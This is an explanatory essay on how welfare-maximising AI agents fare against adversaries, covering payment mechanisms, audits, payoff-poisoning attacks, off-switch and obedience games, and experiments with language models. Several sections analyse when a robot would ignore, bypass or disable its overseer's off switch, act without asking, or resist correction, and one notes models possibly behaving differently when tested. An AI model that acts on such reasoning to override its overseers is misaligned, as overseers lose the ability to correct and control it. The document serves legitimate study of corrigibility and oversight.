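An agent that can see what the adversary does can punish defection, as in the repeated version of the example game. This avoids the problem of scale, because whether punishment deters the adversary depends on the adversary's own preferences, which the agent doesn't have to compare with anyone else's.

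Messages between players are less reliable. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) describes a method by Menon and Baras in which players tell each other whether they are content. The method can work even when some players don't directly affect others, so it might help the first player in the three-player game learn that its choice matters to the second. But a deviant that distorts its payoffs will also send misleading messages, because its contentment depends on those payoffs.

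### Payments that make honesty the best policy

If the agent can charge the parties money, it can ask for their utilities and remove their reason to lie. The best-known method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Each party reports how much each outcome is worth to it in money, and the agent picks the outcome with the highest reported total. Any party whose report changes the decision pays the amount that the change costs everyone else.

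Suppose the noisy machines are worth $100 to the workshop and cost the neighbour $60. If both report truthfully, the agent allows the machines and the workshop pays $60. The workshop would gain nothing by claiming more than $100, because the price depends only on the neighbour's report. If the neighbour claimed a loss of $120, the agent would stop the machines, but the neighbour would have to pay $100 to avoid a loss of $60. Each party's report affects whether it gets its way but not the price it would pay for that, so neither can gain by lying.

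The workshop's $60 can't go to the neighbour, because the neighbour would then claim a loss of $99 to get more compensation. The mechanism therefore doesn't resolve Moreh's complaint about people who bear other people's noise without compensation. In general, no mechanism can guarantee the highest total welfare, honest reports, voluntary participation and a balanced budget at once.

Reporting honestly is the best strategy here only if each party cares only about its own outcome and its own money. Suppose the neighbour hates the workshop's owner. By claiming a loss of $99, the neighbour can raise the workshop's bill from $60 to $99 at no cost to itself. The machines still run, so the decision is still correct. But the neighbour has to guess what the machines are worth to the workshop. If it guesses too high and claims $110, the agent stops the machines and the parties lose a net benefit of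 $40. A friendly neighbour would instead have an incentive to understate its loss to save the workshop money. The mechanism is therefore least reliable against a malicious adversary.

Even honest reports give amounts of money, not welfare. A rich thief might truthfully offer $1,000 for medicine when the patient who needs it has only $100. To find out who would gain more welfare, the agent still has to decide how much a dollar is worth to each of them.

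### Audits

The agent can also check some of the claims. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) consider an organisation that pays people according to what they report about themselves and can't afford to check everyone. Their example is the US Supplemental Security Income programme, which pays only applicants who report having less than $2,000 in countable assets.

The organisation announces how often it will audit each kind of claim, and the claimants respond in whatever way is best for them. If several patterns of response are equally good for them, Das and colleagues assume the claimants choose the one that is worst for the organisation. Das and colleagues then look for the audit rates that give the organisation the best result under that assumption.

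In one of their cases, half the claimants are entitled to 1 unit and half to 2. An honest claim from the first group produces a value of 3, an honest claim from the second produces 4, and a false claim produces nothing. An audit costs 1, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. If the organisation audits a share p of the claims for 2, someone entitled to 1 gets 1 by being honest and expects 2 − 4p by lying, so honesty is better for them if p is above 25%.

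Payments and penalties cancel out because whatever one side pays, the other receives, so total welfare is the value of the honest claims minus the cost of the audits. With no audits, everyone claims 2 and welfare is 2 per claimant. With p at exactly 25%, lying and honesty are equally good for the first group, so in the worst case they all lie and welfare falls to 1.75, which is worse than not auditing at all. With p slightly above 25%, everyone is honest and welfare rises to almost 3.4.

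Das and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes as close as required to the best worst-case welfare. It can't always reach the best exactly. In this case, an audit rate of 25% fails, and any rate above 25% could be slightly lower. They also prove that a higher penalty never makes the best achievable result worse, because the organisation can audit less and keep the same incentives. If the penalty here were 8, any rate above 12.5% would be enough.

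The method requires the organisation to commit to its audits in advance. Once the claims are in, a welfare-maximiser with λ = 1 has no reason to audit anyone, because each audit costs 1 and a penalty only moves money between parties. Claimants who foresee this will lie. The agent's threats of retaliation are hard to believe for the same reason, and the agent needs a binding rule to solve this problem.

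The audits must also be able to detect a false claim, and the penalty must be at least as large as the payment. An auditor can check a bank balance, but no record shows how much an adversary would suffer from losing a contract. Audits can therefore verify many of the facts that go into W, but they can't establish the scale. Das and colleagues call the claimants adversarial, but none of the claimants gives up any benefit to hurt the organisation, so the paper's guarantee doesn't cover an adversary that would accept a penalty to do harm.

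### Corrupting what another player observes

Shah and Marden's deviant falsifies its own payoffs, but an attacker could falsify another player's. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies games with a single Nash equilibrium, which the players gradually learn to reach. The attacker changes only the payoffs that one victim observes.

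In Yao and colleagues' test market, firms choose how much to produce, and higher total output lowers everyone's price. With ten firms and the paper's numbers, each firm produces about 16.4 units at equilibrium. Suppose an attacker makes one firm believe that its best output is always 5 units lower than it is. The other firms respond to the victim's lower output by producing more, which leads the victim to cut back further. The victim ends up producing about 7.3 units, and each of the others about 17.3. The victim's profit falls by more than half, while each rival's rises by 11%.

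The firms' combined profit rises by about 5%. The attack moves the players away from their equilibrium, which need not lower the total. Yao and colleagues' result is therefore a reason for caution about where learning leads, but it doesn't prove anything about welfare.

Yao and colleagues design the false payoffs to match the true ones at the output that the victim wrongly thinks is best. The attacker therefore has to change the payoffs less as the victim approaches that output, and the average change per round shrinks towards zero. The attack works against any learning method that converges to equilibrium fast enough, provided the game is suitably smooth and the attacker knows the victim's true payoffs. In simulations with 10, 50 and 100 firms, the attack always moved the market away from equilibrium, but by less when there were more firms.

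Players can protect themselves by learning more slowly. Yao and colleagues show that the fastest known method for these games can withstand total corruption that grows as T^0.75, where T is the number of rounds, and a slower version can withstand T^0.95. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 32,000 units of corruption over a million rounds for the fast version and 500,000 for the slow one. But over those rounds, the guaranteed squared distance from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1,000 for the fast version and only about 4 for the slow one.

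This defence works only if the average corruption per round shrinks towards zero. Shah and Marden's deviant keeps treating a payoff of 0.8 as 0.9 in every round after the group has settled, so the total corruption grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

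## Why designers limit an agent's own welfare calculations

An agent's welfare estimates can contain errors even if nobody has corrupted its data. An agent that always picks the act with the highest estimate tends to pick one that it has overrated. For this and other reasons, a designer who wants as much welfare as possible may still prevent an agent from acting on its own calculation of W.

### The optimizer's curse

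Suppose ten acts are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, so no single estimate is biased. But the highest of the ten estimates is too high by about 1.54 on average, and with a hundred acts the average excess would be about 2.5. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

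When the acts are equally good, the agent loses nothing by choosing the one it overrates most. The optimiser's curse does more harm when the agent understands some acts better than others. Suppose it knows that a familiar act is worth 1 and is also considering ten unfamiliar acts, each really worth 0. If its estimates of the unfamiliar acts have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, at least one of the ten will look better than the familiar act about 82% of the time.

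An adversary can exploit this by choosing which acts the agent considers. Suppose it drafts a thousand versions of a deal, each of which would lower W by 2. If the agent's errors are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one version looks better to the agent than the familiar act. If the adversary can predict the agent's estimates, it will offer that version.

The agent can protect itself by moving its estimates towards what such acts are usually worth. If the true values of unfamiliar acts vary around 0 about as much as the errors do, it should halve each estimate. It would then prefer one of the ten worthless acts only 21% of the time, and the adversary would succeed with its thousand drafts only 3% of the time. But an adversary with a million drafts would almost certainly find one that passed.

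A second opinion gives better protection. If a reviewer's errors were as large as the agent's but independent of them, the reviewer would prefer the chosen deal to the familiar act only about one time in 740, assuming the adversary hasn't searched for the reviewer's errors too.

### The off-switch game

An agent that maximises its own estimate of welfare might not accept a reviewer's decision. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when it would. In their game, a robot's only goal is to do what is best for a human. It is considering an action that would be worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

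Acting at once is worth E[U], the expected value of U. A rational human allows the act if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the robot's action has a utility U of +10 with a probability of 70% and −10 with a probability of 30%. Acting at once is worth 4 (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10). Waiting is worth 7, because the human blocks the action when it would be harmful. The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone without being forced to, because a human who presses it prevents what the robot itself counts as a loss.

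The argument works only if the human's choice depends on U. If instead lightning might hit the switch, so the robot got to act with the same probability p whatever U was, waiting would be worth 4p, which is at most 4.

Humans also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e.

This is more than 4 when e is below 30%, which is also the probability that acting at once would do harm. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer to anyone who is wrong less often than its own best guess.

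Suppose the robot is certain that U is +10, although the true probability is still 70%. It values acting at 10 and waiting at 10 × (1 − e), so any chance of human error makes acting look better. If e is 5%, the robot acts, even though the true expected value of acting is 4 and that of waiting is 6.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the human's preferences has a reason to act first unless the human is perfectly rational. Overconfidence short of certainty has a similar effect. A robot that wrongly puts the probability of +10 at 95% will defer only if the human errs less than 5% of the time.

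Sometimes a robot is right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

They also consider a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She lets the robot act with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the act's value to her and a higher β means more errors. With β = 5, she errs about 12% of the time when the act is worth either 10 or −10, and 45% of the time when it is worth either 1 or −1. A robot that is 70% sure the act is good should therefore wait for her decision when the stakes are 10, because waiting has an expected value of 5.8 and acting immediately has 4. When the stakes are 1, it should act immediately, because waiting has an expected value of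 0.25 and acting has 0.4.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the act rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions track U. The second is the robot's expected loss if her decisions did not depend on U.

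A robot designed to be as uncertain as possible would be less useful. In a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy reading of U, its average value to the human was highest when its uncertainty matched the actual noise. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but lowered that value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Different kinds of human error

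In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) treat a human who makes mistakes as a rational player who sometimes tries to minimise the utility U instead of maximising it. This works because the human has only two options, so a mistake always means choosing the worse one. Their method applies to any beliefs about U, and to a human who makes one kind of mistake more often than the other.

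If the human wrongly stops a good act with probability s and wrongly allows a harmful one with probability h, waiting in the example is worth 7 × (1 − s) − 3h. When she approves everything, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting at once, so the robot loses nothing by asking her. Waiting is worth only 3.5 if she blocks every harmful act but also half of the good ones. The robot therefore has more reason to bypass an overcautious overseer than a careless one.

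Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find it counterintuitive to model a fallible human as someone who minimises utility, and object that the robot in that model never learns the human's preferences. In their version, the human first compares pairs of options, such as different amounts of butter in a risotto, and tells the robot which option in each pair she prefers. She sometimes misjudges options that are close in value. The robot estimates her preferences from these answers, then decides whether to make a new recipe, ask her first, or do nothing.

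If a human can make mistakes, a robot that is certain of her preferences never consults her. If consulting her carries a penalty, such a robot never does so even when she makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy answers. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her preferences, as an ordinary neural network would, never consulted her. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they used rough approximations.

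### What obedience costs

A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives a robot an order in every round. The robot can obey, or it can infer her preferences from all her orders so far and do what it thinks she would like best. The paper proves that a robot with a correct model of the human does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that blind obedience is optimal only if the human never errs.

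The more mistakes the human makes, the more a disobedient robot can eventually gain for her. The robot also takes longer to learn what she wants, because her orders are less reliable evidence. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are right.

These gains depend on the model including everything the human cares about. Suppose a robot compares three routes only by length and scenery, and the middle route is exactly halfway between the other two on both. Whatever weights the robot puts on length and scenery, the middle route is never the single best. If the human orders the robot to take the middle route because the others cross unsafe bridges, the robot will conclude that she has made a mistake. A welfare-maximiser whose theory of welfare leaves out something important has the same problem.

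In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose model of human preferences left out relevant features obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

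Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one on its own. Their estimation method can nearly always explain a single order, so frequent failures suggest a gap in the model, and the robot then keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience until their models are more reliable.

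### Ways for the robot to avoid deferring

Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to wait only if the human is its best source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the example, an investigation that reveals U but reduces the payoff by c is worth 7 − c, compared with 7 − 10e for waiting. If the human errs 5% of the time, the robot will bypass her whenever investigating reduces the payoff by less than 0.5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what else the robot can find out and on how accurate its confidence is. It also cites Carey's objection that a robot with mistaken beliefs about the human's values or rationality may still resist correction. For example, a robot that thinks she errs 40% of the time will act at once, even if her real error rate is 5%.

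*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the off-switch result assumes the robot is already trying to maximise the human's utility, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. The paper proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing the modified goal accepts changes to it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks the agent's aims, putting obeying commands and preserving access to the off switch above ordinary benefits. Those benefits matter only when acts are equal on the higher aims, so no gain in welfare can outweigh an order to stop, and this agent doesn't maximise W. The paper also shows that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent. An obedient agent can do great harm if its overseer gives it bad orders, and an agent that ignores its overseer might happen to do good.

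### Sending an agent with different goals

Even a welfare-maximiser that never makes a mistake can serve its designer badly, because adversaries can predict what it will do. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling suggested sending a representative with different incentives. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

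In 1987, the economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd studied this kind of strategic delegation in companies whose owners choose what to reward their managers for. Suppose two firms make the same product, and the profit on each unit is $60 minus $1 for every unit the two firms make in total. If both firms maximise profit, each makes 20 units and earns $400. Now suppose one owner gives her manager a suitable bonus for sales, and the other firm knows it. Her manager makes 30 units and the other firm cuts back to 15, so her firm earns $450 and the other earns $225.

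With the other firm making 15 units, her manager could earn more profit by making 22.5 units instead of 30. But the other firm makes only 15 because it knows that her manager cares about sales. The other owner can respond in the same way, and when both do, each firm makes 24 units and earns only $288. Customers gain from the lower price. Fershtman and Judd found the opposite incentive when firms compete by setting prices, because owners then want less aggressive managers.

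The same trick can help a designer who cares about W. Suppose the adversary in the example game moves first and the agent sees its choice. The designer could build the agent to subtract 5 from W whenever it cooperates with a defector. The agent then defects against a defector (4 against 3) and cooperates with a cooperator (10 against 8). A selfish adversary therefore does better by cooperating, and the total rises from 8 to 10.

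This has the same effect as a commitment by the agent, except that the designer makes it in advance. It works only if the adversary knows what the agent values and believes that the designer won't intervene. If the designer keeps the power to overrule the agent, the adversary can defect and expect her to make the agent cooperate, because that would raise the total from 4 to 8. A safeguard against the agent's errors can therefore make the agent easier to exploit.

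### Alignment and capability in delegation games

When an agent produces a bad result, it may have had the wrong goal or failed to achieve its goal. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) measure these possibilities separately in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, each of several people (the principals) has an agent that acts for them.

Alignment measures how closely the agent's preferences match its principal's, after both utility functions are put on a standard scale. It is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. Capability measures how much of the available range of its own utility the agent achieves, given what the others do. If the agent could have got anything from 2 to 12 and gets 10, its capability is 0.8.

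Sourbut and colleagues prove that alignment and capability can occur in any combination. So evidence that an agent is good at reaching its goals is not evidence that its principal shares them. Better estimates would reduce the optimizer's curse but not misalignment, because they would only help a misaligned agent pursue the wrong goal.

Even if each agent is perfect, they can produce poor results together. Two self-driving cars may both take the better road and delay each other, just as both hot-dog vendors went to the beach. Sourbut and colleagues therefore also measure how closely the agents' preferences match and how well the agents cooperate.

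Even agents that are perfectly aligned with their own principals and cooperate perfectly may fail to maximise those principals' total welfare. This is another case of the problem of interpersonal comparison, because the alignment measure ignores the size of the units in which each agent measures welfare. Each agent can therefore have exactly its principal's preferences while the group gives some principals too much weight.

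In randomly generated games with about ten outcomes, the principals' welfare rose with all four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. Sourbut and colleagues also found alignment much easier to estimate than capability, because an observer may never see the better outcomes that an incapable agent missed. But their estimates used samples of both the agents' and the principals' payoffs, and a designer who could observe an agent's real payoffs would already have solved much of the problem.

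### The abusability objection

People can also misuse the idea of maximising welfare, and *The Abusability Objection* (Chappell, 2023) discusses two ways this could happen. People may sincerely try to maximise welfare but do great harm because they calculate badly, or they may use the "greater good" as an excuse for harm they already wanted to do.

Chappell replies that utilitarianism is a standard for judging acts and doesn't require people to calculate the welfare effects of everything they do. If ordinary moral rules are more reliable than calculations that contradict them, utilitarians should usually follow the rules. By definition, the decision procedure utilitarians should use can't predictably do worse than an available alternative, because they should then use the alternative. This is true, but a designer still needs to know what the procedure is and how to make an agent follow it.

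Rules that limit an agent's own welfare calculations can be rules of thumb, which allow exceptions, or policies, which don't. Chappell applies this distinction to someone who claims that only torturing a suspect will stop a nuclear bomb. Torture might be justified if millions of lives really depended on it, but the law should still punish every torturer. Someone who sincerely believed that millions would die should be willing to go to prison, so being unwilling casts doubt on the claim.

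Some philosophers go further and argue that utilitarianism is self-effacing, meaning it implies that people should believe some other theory. Chappell answers that any reasonable theory would imply this in some circumstances. If a demon threatened to torture everyone forever unless you let it brainwash you into a false moral view, you should agree, but that wouldn't show that your original view was false. Chappell would rather explain the utilitarian case for moral rules than deceive people about the theory.

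Chappell's reply defends the truth of utilitarianism, but a designer has to decide how an agent should make choices. The designer can agree that the best act is always the one that produces the most welfare, and still expect an agent that follows rules to choose that act more often than one that calculates welfare.

### Hare's two levels

The philosopher R. M. Hare developed this idea in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles such as keeping promises and not killing. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an "archangel", with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could use critical thinking all the time, and a "prole", who couldn't use it at all. Real people have some qualities of both, so they need both levels.

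An agent would need more than great computing power to be an archangel. It would also need to know the facts, including what other people want, and an adversary can hide those however fast the agent calculates. And it would need to have no bias in its own favour, but an agent that benefits from an exception to a rule may judge the exception too favourably.

If the agent switches to Hare's critical level of thinking in emergencies, adversaries will stage emergencies, just as they would make serious threats against an agent that gives in only to serious threats. Hare's theory helps only if the agent has decided in advance what counts as a genuine emergency.

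### The unilateralist's curse

Several well-meaning agents can do more harm than one, even if each is equally careful. Suppose five agents could each release a dangerous technology that would lower W by 1. Each agent estimates the effect on W, with an independent error whose standard error is 1, and releases the technology if its estimate is positive. A single agent would release it about 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the five would is 58%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse.

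The unilateralist's curse resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the most optimistic agent takes the place of the most overrated act. An adversary that wants a technology released can approach every agent able to release it and needs to persuade only one.

Bostrom and his colleagues argue that agents in this position should defer more to the group. The chance of a release would fall to about 3% if the five followed a majority vote, and to about 1% if they averaged their estimates. Giving each agent a veto would prevent nearly all harmful releases, but if the technology would actually raise W by 1, at least one of the five would block it 58% of the time. Voting helps much less if the agents are copies of one another, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

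### When the overseer knows less than the agent

All these limits are costly when the agent's calculation is better than the overseer's. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider an AI that knows things the human doesn't. In one of their examples, the human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which system its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

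| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. On the old system, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On the new system it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over all four combinations is 1.

The human and the AI do better if the AI runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new system. Their average payoff is then 7/4, because code for the old system gains 3 on that system and loses only 1 on the new one. Under this plan, which is the best available, the AI acts without asking her half the time, even though they want exactly the same thing and she makes no mistakes.

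Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything the other knows, that party can safely make the decision alone. When neither does, simple remedies can fail, because giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make it optimal for the AI to defer less often.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a game in which an agent does something it knows is harmful because its overseer lacks its information. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. This is worth +430 to its operator if the shelf is sound and −840 on average if a bracket is giving way. The robot can see the bracket is giving way, but the operator can't, and she puts the probability at only 30%. She therefore expects a gain of 49 (0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840) and would approve if the robot asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100,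 so the robot goes ahead without asking.

The operator would stop the robot if she understood that it asks only when something is wrong. Stopping it would raise the expected payoff by 96, even allowing for the robot's uncertainty about her priorities. Tong finds that the operator can also come to distrust such proposals over repeated rounds, by seeing how they turn out or learning what the robot's requests mean.

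The example supports improving communication as much as it supports trusting the robot's calculation. The robot in Tong's game also has no way to cancel the act itself. A designer could let an agent stop on its own judgement while still requiring approval before it acts. This would have prevented the accident, but it wouldn't achieve the 7/4 in the file-deletion game, where the AI has to act without permission.

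### When the overseer may be hostile

An adversary might also gain control of the off switch. Wängberg and colleagues' method covers this case, because a hostile overseer makes the same choices as a human who is always wrong. In the example with stakes of +10 and −10, deferring to a hostile overseer is worth −3, while acting at once is worth 4. If the overseer is hostile with probability q and otherwise always right, deferring is worth 7 − 10q. The agent should therefore ignore the overseer if q is above 30%.

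An agent that applies this rule has to judge who is hostile, and adversaries can try to mislead it. Suppose 1% of overseers are hostile, and the agent recognises 90% of them but also wrongly suspects 5% of the legitimate ones. Only about 15% of the overseers it suspects are hostile. Deferring to a suspected overseer is still worth about 5.5, so the agent should defer despite its suspicion. It should stop deferring at a lower probability of hostility if a hostile overseer could do more damage than approving one bad act or blocking one good one, for instance by changing the agent's goals.

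## What experiments with people and language models show

Researchers have trained software agents to maximise total welfare, asked language models to resolve conflicts, and observed people playing games for money. The trained agents come closest to a welfare-maximiser, because their designers made total welfare the reward.

### Learning agents with moral rewards

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi had pairs of simple learning agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. Each agent sees only what both players did in the previous round. It tries both acts and gradually learns to favour whichever brings more reward. A selfish agent's reward is its own payoff, and a utilitarian agent's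 reward is the sum of the two payoffs, which is W with λ = 1. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 100 times.

By the end, the selfish agent was exploiting the utilitarian one in all 100 runs. As in the example game, their combined payoff was higher than under mutual defection (5 per round instead of 4), but the utilitarian agent got only 1 of the 5. When two utilitarian agents played each other, they always cooperated, for a combined payoff of 6.

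The utilitarian agent could have done better against the selfish one by playing tit-for-tat, which means copying the opponent's last move. The agents gave each round 10% less weight than the one before, so a selfish agent facing tit-for-tat would value permanent cooperation at 30 and permanent defection at 22. The utilitarian agents remembered enough to play tit-for-tat but never learned to, probably because punishing a defector lowers the two agents' combined payoff at first.

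Two other moral rewards gave no better protection. One agent lost points for defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated, and another gained points whenever it cooperated. The selfish agent exploited both in every run, even though the first could have defected against a defector without penalty. An agent rewarded for equal payoffs protected itself by defecting against the selfish agent. But two such agents defected against each other in half of the runs, and they exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. With longer training, they slowly learned to cooperate.

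How often the selfish agent exploited the utilitarian one depended on the game. In Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst result for both players, this happened in just over half of the runs. In the Stag Hunt, where the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, it happened in at most 43%.

Tennant and colleagues describe their agents as very simplified versions of the ethical theories. Those agents also could not choose their opponents. In another study, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi let 16 agents choose partners after seeing everyone's last move. They found that certain types of moral agent could steer selfish agents towards cooperation.

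A utilitarian agent can defend itself by choosing its partners. In the 2024 version of the game, cooperating with a cooperator produces a total payoff of 6, and cooperating with a defector produces 4. So avoiding defectors raises the total in the agent's own games, while punishing them lowers it. An agent that has to deal with one particular adversary doesn't have this defence.

### Training a language model on total welfare

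Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small language model, Gemma2-2b, with the same utilitarian reward. The model received a table of payoffs and the moves from the previous round. The researchers replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels so that the model couldn't simply repeat text about the prisoner's dilemma from its original training data.

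After the model learned to cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent, the researchers tested it in five games against an opponent that moved at random. It cooperated almost every time, regardless of the opponent's last move or the payoffs. In one of these games, both players get 1 if they choose the act labelled as cooperation, both get 4 if they choose the other act, and neither gets anything if their choices differ. Against a random opponent, cooperating produces an expected total payoff of 1 and defecting produces 4, so a welfare-maximiser should defect.

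Tennant and colleagues had rewarded the model for high totals, but it seems to have learned to cooperate regardless of the total. They suggest that this may be because they trained it only on a game where mutual cooperation gives the highest total. An unconditional cooperator and a welfare-maximiser would behave identically in that game, so a designer couldn't tell them apart by testing only there. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two labels used in training, the model's behaviour changed, which suggests that its choices depended partly on the labels themselves.

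A second version of the model lost points for defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated. In all five games, it almost never defected after the opponent cooperated, but it usually defected after the opponent defected. This rule made it harder for defectors to exploit than the utilitarian reward did. A larger model with more varied training might learn to maximise the total, but this experiment didn't test that.

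*MoralReason* (2025) trained a language model on moral dilemmas that involved no play against an opponent, and raised its utilitarian score on unfamiliar dilemmas from about 0.21 to 0.96. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained GPT-4o on the best choices for a selfish player and for a moral one in prisoner's dilemmas where one player moves first. The researchers calculated those choices from a single fixed set of beliefs, so the model got no practice in revising its beliefs about an opponent.

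### Language models in described conflicts

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models choose without such training. It started with 1,612 entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, classified 604 of them as involving parties whose choices affect one another. The model matched these entries to six standard two-player games, wrote a scenario with payoffs for each match, and graded the scenarios for realism and fit with the intended game. Of 1,816 scenarios, 1,535 passed. Two people who independently classified a sample of 30 agreed on 26.

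In one scenario, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. A rival state faces the same choice, and the minister's worst outcome is to accept limits while the rival speeds up. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended speeding up.

The benchmark's main measure is "utilitarian accuracy", the share of cases in which a model's choices lead to the highest total payoff. In the main results, the same model chooses for both sides. Some of the scores were:

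| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Concert game | Stag Hunt | Matching game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 68% | 70% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 44% | 84% | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 40% | 31% | 81% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 57% | 31% | 92% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 50% | 20% | 88% | 35% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 77% | 47% | 57% | 80% | 61% |

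The last column also includes 28 scenarios in which the players' interests don't conflict, and almost every model chose correctly in those. More capable models didn't consistently score higher.

A high score doesn't show that a model is maximising welfare. In every prisoner's dilemma in the benchmark, mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff, the highest payoff for the worse-off player and the highest Nash product. A model that cared about fairness, or that had simply learned to cooperate, would therefore score just as well as a welfare-maximiser.

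The models' choices also depended on how the researchers presented the game. When the researchers added the numerical payoffs to the stories, utilitarian accuracy in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. The total payoffs hadn't changed, so a welfare-maximiser that treated the numbers as welfare should still have cooperated. But a model might reasonably treat bare numbers as points in a game and try to win.

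Cobben and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of four models. When the outcome was the best one, reasoning about total welfare appeared 21 percentage points more often, and reasoning about maximising one's own payoff appeared 27 points less often. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the written reasoning produced the choices.

The researchers then added descriptions of five institutions to the scenarios and tested six models. A trusted mediator who privately recommends an act to each side helped most, raising average accuracy from 62% to about 93%. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. In Chicken, both sides refused to give way in 6% of cases without any intervention, but in 38% with contracts and 26% with messages between the players. Models often refused to give way when the researchers told them that the other side would. A selfish player would do the same,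 since someone who expects the other side to give way has no selfish reason to give way too.

### What described games leave out

In these scenarios, the models advise someone on a single decision. The opponent does not learn from the model's behaviour, hide its aims or follow up with a threat. A model that recommends the welfare-maximising act here might still pay every extortionist, or believe an adversary that exaggerates how much it has at stake.

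Even a different partner can change the result. When Cobben and colleagues combined the choices of different models, accuracy fell by 6 points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. If one defence minister had taken advice from Claude and the other from Grok, the minister advised by Claude would have got his worst outcome.

The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores may not describe the newer ones their developers have since released. Models might also behave differently when they recognise a test. Cobben and colleagues used another language model to look for signs of this in the reasoning of ten models. They found that recognising a test had apparently affected only 0.34% of the samples, but this check would miss any reasoning the models didn't write down.

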